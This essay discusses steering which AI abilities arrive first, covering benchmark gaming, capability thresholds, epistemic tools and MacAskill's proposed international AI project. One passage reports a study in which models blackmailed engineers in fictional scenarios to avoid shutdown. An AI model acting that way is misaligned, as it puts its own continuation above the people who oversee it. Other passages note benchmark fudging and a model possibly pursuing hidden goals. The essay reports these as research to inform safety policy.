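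Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) similarly say in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that metrics speed up progress mainly by allowing fast automated learning, as when AlphaGo improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, but also by giving developers something to aim for. According to BlueDot Impact, about half of the evaluations that companies publish with new models measure general capabilities and the other half dangerous ones. Few measure specific beneficial abilities such as defending a network or checking facts. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because no strong benchmark exists for it. That is hard to confirm, because an ability that is difficult to measure may also be difficult to train for other reasons.

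Tests of dangerous abilities can also be used for training. A public set of exploit-writing tasks with automatic scoring could be used with little change to train a model to write exploits, which gives evaluators a reason to keep some tasks private.

Developers who aim for a target can also raise their score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes developers who choose training examples so similar to a test's questions that the effect resembles memorisation. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

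Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such gaming across the industry. They estimated models' capabilities from nine benchmarks on which a leading developer had reported a score, and again from ten on which no leading developer had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this one may be due to chance. The result is some evidence against widespread gaming, but it can't show whether targets work, because training that really improved an ability would raise scores on both sets of benchmarks.

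### Tests as limits

A limit affects developers because crossing it has consequences. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to everyone. One of its main reasons was the model's skill at writing exploits, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

A restricted or delayed release costs a developer sales, and the prospect of that loss can discourage it from training an ability. A threshold discourages training only if crossing it would cost the developer more than the ability is worth. Suppose training a model to write exploits would earn a company $20 million from security firms but push the model over a threshold that requires extra precautions. The company would do better to skip the training if those precautions cost $100 million, but to go ahead if they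 cost $10 million.

The danger measured in Mythos Preview affected who could use the ability but did not change the ability itself. Anthropic's decision to leave cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training is closer to what a limit should achieve, though the company may have had other reasons for it.

Limits also give developers a reason to put less effort into eliciting a model's abilities during testing, because less effort produces a lower score. An outside evaluator who repeats the test can reduce this problem. Once a model has crossed a threshold, its developer has already had to take the precautions and has little reason to limit the ability further unless there is a higher threshold.

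### Little evidence that published tests change training

Few public records show that a published test changed what a developer trained. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks. The interviewees hoped such benchmarks would guide progress and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but hadn't learned whether other developers had adopted it.

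The participants who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. One pointed out that a bad score has no clear consequences, and thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

Five people are too few to represent the field, and these five worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not weapons or hacking. A benchmark may also have users its developer never hears about. But if benchmarks regularly changed how companies train models, benchmark developers would probably have seen more signs of it.

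In the best-documented case, Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It later changed its safety training, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al.) reports tests of which changes worked. However, the study measured a propensity rather than a capability, so the case does not show that a test can change a capability profile. Anthropic had also written the test and found the same problem in its own checks while training Claude 4, so it might have changed the training even if it had published nothing.

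There is better evidence that developers specialise, as Anthropic did in coding, but customer demand for coding agents could explain that as well as benchmarks could. It is therefore plausible, but largely unproven, that outsiders can change an AI system's capability profile by publishing a test.

### The case for good judgement first

If outsiders can influence which abilities come first, they have to decide which to favour. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argues for epistemic abilities, which help people learn what is true and predict what will happen. He wants AI to be better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods, and better at understanding the world than at building new technology. He also wants developers to be able to use all the knowledge in their models, so that a model can't pursue its own goals with knowledge its developers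 can't access.

He argues that these abilities matter because hardly anyone in power wants human extinction or an AI takeover. If either happened, he thinks, it would most likely be through an "unforced error" by people who had underestimated the risk. He says he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one person's judgement, and it assumes that people who understand a danger can avoid it. But two rivals might both see the danger and still race because neither trusts the other to stop. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore also recommend tools that help rivals negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them.

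Finnveden's second argument, which he considers less solid, is that early differences in the quality of people's judgement could last (path dependence), because people who reason badly also struggle to recognise better reasoning. People may also be more willing to support a truth-seeking method before they learn that it contradicts them. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* adds that developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, so early errors can spread. People and institutions adapt to deception, but may do so too slowly if AI changes what they read and hear much faster than earlier technologies did.

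The argument from timing depends only on a temporary lead. If good forecasting tools would arrive in June and a dangerous ability in March, speeding up the tools by four months would bring them out in February, before the dangerous ability. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect companies to build most of the valuable applications eventually, so outside funding might bring the most profitable ones forward by only weeks or months. They think it could bring neglected ones forward by many months or even years.

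Epistemic abilities may need help because their results are harder to check than a program's, which makes these abilities harder to train. Finnveden notes that building technology also tends to be more specialised, easier to describe mathematically and less political than epistemic work.

He suggests several ways to supply the missing feedback. AI systems could write huge numbers of forecasting questions and later look up the answers, so that other models could train on them. Researchers could also try past-casting, in which a model learns only from text written before a certain date and then predicts what happened next. If a model were trained on nothing written after 2020, researchers could score its three-year forecasts the same day. But it is difficult to date text reliably. If a newspaper updated a 2019 article in 2022, for example, the article could reveal the answer.

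### The risks of judgement tools

The people who make this case also see risks in it, and Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names two main ones. One is epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool leads people away from the truth and nobody can tell. This is most likely where answers are hard to check. Unlike a forecast, a philosophical argument can't be checked against later events, so it is hard to tell whether it has clarified a question or only feels as if it has.

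The other risk is trust lock-in, where people come to rely on a mediocre or biased tool that recommends itself and talks down its rivals, and better tools never displace it. Forethought also worries that whoever has the best tools could use them to gain money and power, and that users could lose the habit of thinking critically. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that tools for coordination could help a small group hold on to power, or let one side extort another by making its threats more credible.

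Forethought argues that some tool will be first in any case, so careful builders who hold back to avoid making lock-in more likely only leave the advantage to others. That is a good reason to push for early adoption only if outsiders can check that the tool deserves their trust. Forethought recommends tools that others can audit, and suggests that groups with better incentives but less money focus on publicly evaluating other people's tools. Given these risks, forecasting is safer to advance first than ethical advice, because its mistakes eventually come to light.

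### A monopoly on the most dangerous training only

The philosopher William MacAskill applied this thinking to governments in a January 2026 Forethought note on international AI projects. Most earlier plans would put all AI development above a certain amount of computation under an international project. MacAskill objects that this would block the most helpful abilities along with the most dangerous ones.

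He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at the ability to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. A private company could still do a very large run for cancer screening, or a small one aimed at AI research.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a companion piece, contains a draft treaty with a threshold of 10²⁷ operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 170 trillion tokens. The project could change the threshold as training methods improved.

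MacAskill describes two ways to apply the rule. It could require companies to get permission for every training run above the threshold, or it could let them train freely but make it illegal to produce a model that meaningfully automates AI research. He considers the first option more restrictive and the second riskier. Only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so under either option inspectors could test each model repeatedly during training or even work inside the company. Penalties could include prison or a ban on training further models.

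Governments would also pay for helpful abilities, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. They could give grants, award prizes, build the systems themselves or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that does not exist yet. For example, a government might promise to spend $200 million on access to the first system that reaches a stated level of forecasting accuracy, and it would pay nothing if no company succeeded.

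A prize or purchase commitment pays developers for passing a test, so it works only as well as the test does. Forecasting can be tested well enough for this, but a company could win a prize for ethical deliberation by building a system that merely impressed the judges. A grant may be safer for ethical deliberation, because the government can fund the research without defining success in advance.

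MacAskill expects companies to accept his plan more readily than a general ban, since they could continue most of their research and profit from it. Countries outside the project would still get many advanced AI abilities, which would give them less reason to race. Some abilities are worth sharing with a rival, because a tool for finding mutually beneficial agreements works better if both sides have it. However, he describes the note as unfinished and does not plan to continue it, and he says in the companion piece that he has become more hesitant about any international project.

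### Where the proposal could fail

One of the two main risks MacAskill himself names is that the rules will miss a dangerous ability. Rules about what a training run is aimed at are especially likely to miss one, because dangerous abilities can appear without anyone aiming for them. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit software flaws, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The draft treaty is stricter on this point. Its inspectors would check whether training gives a model the ability to automate AI research, whatever the company intended, but they could test only for dangers they had thought of.

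The other risk is that someone will turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for instance by fine-tuning it. A threshold on computation offers little protection against this. Restoring viral knowledge to the largest filtered protein model took tens of millions of times less computation than the treaty's threshold. Teaching a large model to do AI research would probably take far more, but even a run of 10²⁵ operations would be 1% of the threshold. The treaty requires that nobody could realistically make the project's own models unsafe by altering them. Applying the same standard to private companies would close the gap, but it could also stop them from publishing the weights of their most capable models.

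A reader of the note also objected that it is hard to define exactly which AI can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill had compared the problem to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fraud involves deception, so offenders usually know they are committing it. A company could honestly set out to build a coding assistant and end up with a capable AI researcher.

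Commercially available models already do some of this work. In METR's pilot, for example, Claude Fable 5 helped people speed up a fine-tuning program. Whether such a model would be legal depends on what "meaningfully" means. Regulators could set a numerical threshold, for example by banning models that make research teams more than three times as fast in a controlled trial. The threshold would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, and it would be hard to distinguish a 2.8-fold speedup from a 3.2-fold one in small trials, but companies would at least know roughly which models were allowed.

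Inspectors can manage an unclear line between permitted and forbidden abilities when they have only a few companies to watch. A bigger problem is that some forbidden abilities are also profitable. MacAskill argues that companies would have little incentive to break the rules because they could make large profits from AI that can't do AI research. That may be true of a company that sells medical tools, but not of one that mainly sells coding agents, because AI research is largely programming.

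### When better reasoning helps both sides

One objection to the whole strategy is that good judgement isn't a separate skill. A model that forecasts well can weigh evidence, imagine how opponents will react and notice flaws in a plan, abilities that would also help someone plan an attack. Funding work on forecasting might therefore improve general reasoning and bring dangerous abilities sooner too. The strong general factor across models fits this view, as does Anthropic's observation that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing software flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

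Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, who support the strategy, acknowledge that training for one task can improve performance on others, and recommend metrics that minimize this spillover. They add that some spillover does not rule out a benefit. Suppose a grant brings forecasting forward by six months and exploit writing by one. Forecasting's lead over exploit writing grows by five months, but defenders have one month less to prepare for the exploits. Whether the grant was worthwhile depends on how much defenders can do with better forecasts in the time they have.

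Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the same comparison for AI progress as a whole. It argues that applications such as negotiation tools are too far from core AI research to speed it up much. They might attract investment to AI, but they would also draw talented people away from more central work. But methods for automating research in one field may carry over to others, and Forethought accepts that any resulting acceleration of AI is a drawback.

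The reply is strongest for spending that doesn't make the underlying model more capable. A government can pay for a better interface, for training officials to use forecasts, or for public checks of a tool's record. These help people use models' existing judgement and add little to anyone's ability to write exploits. BlueDot Impact similarly recommends teaching models to use a specialised tool for safety research instead of making them better at programming in general. The reply is weakest for broad training in strategy and planning, because a capable attacker needs similar skills.

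The available evidence does not show how large the spillover is. Opus 5's results suggest that general ability raises dangerous skill but does not completely determine it. However, those results are about leaving out a dangerous skill, so they do not directly address the objection, which is about adding a beneficial one.

Researchers could measure the spillover directly by training one copy of a model on forecasting questions and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then testing both on forecasting and on writing exploits. If only forecasting improved, governments could fund forecasting training with little worry. If exploit writing improved nearly as much, they would do more good by spending the money on helping people use existing models.
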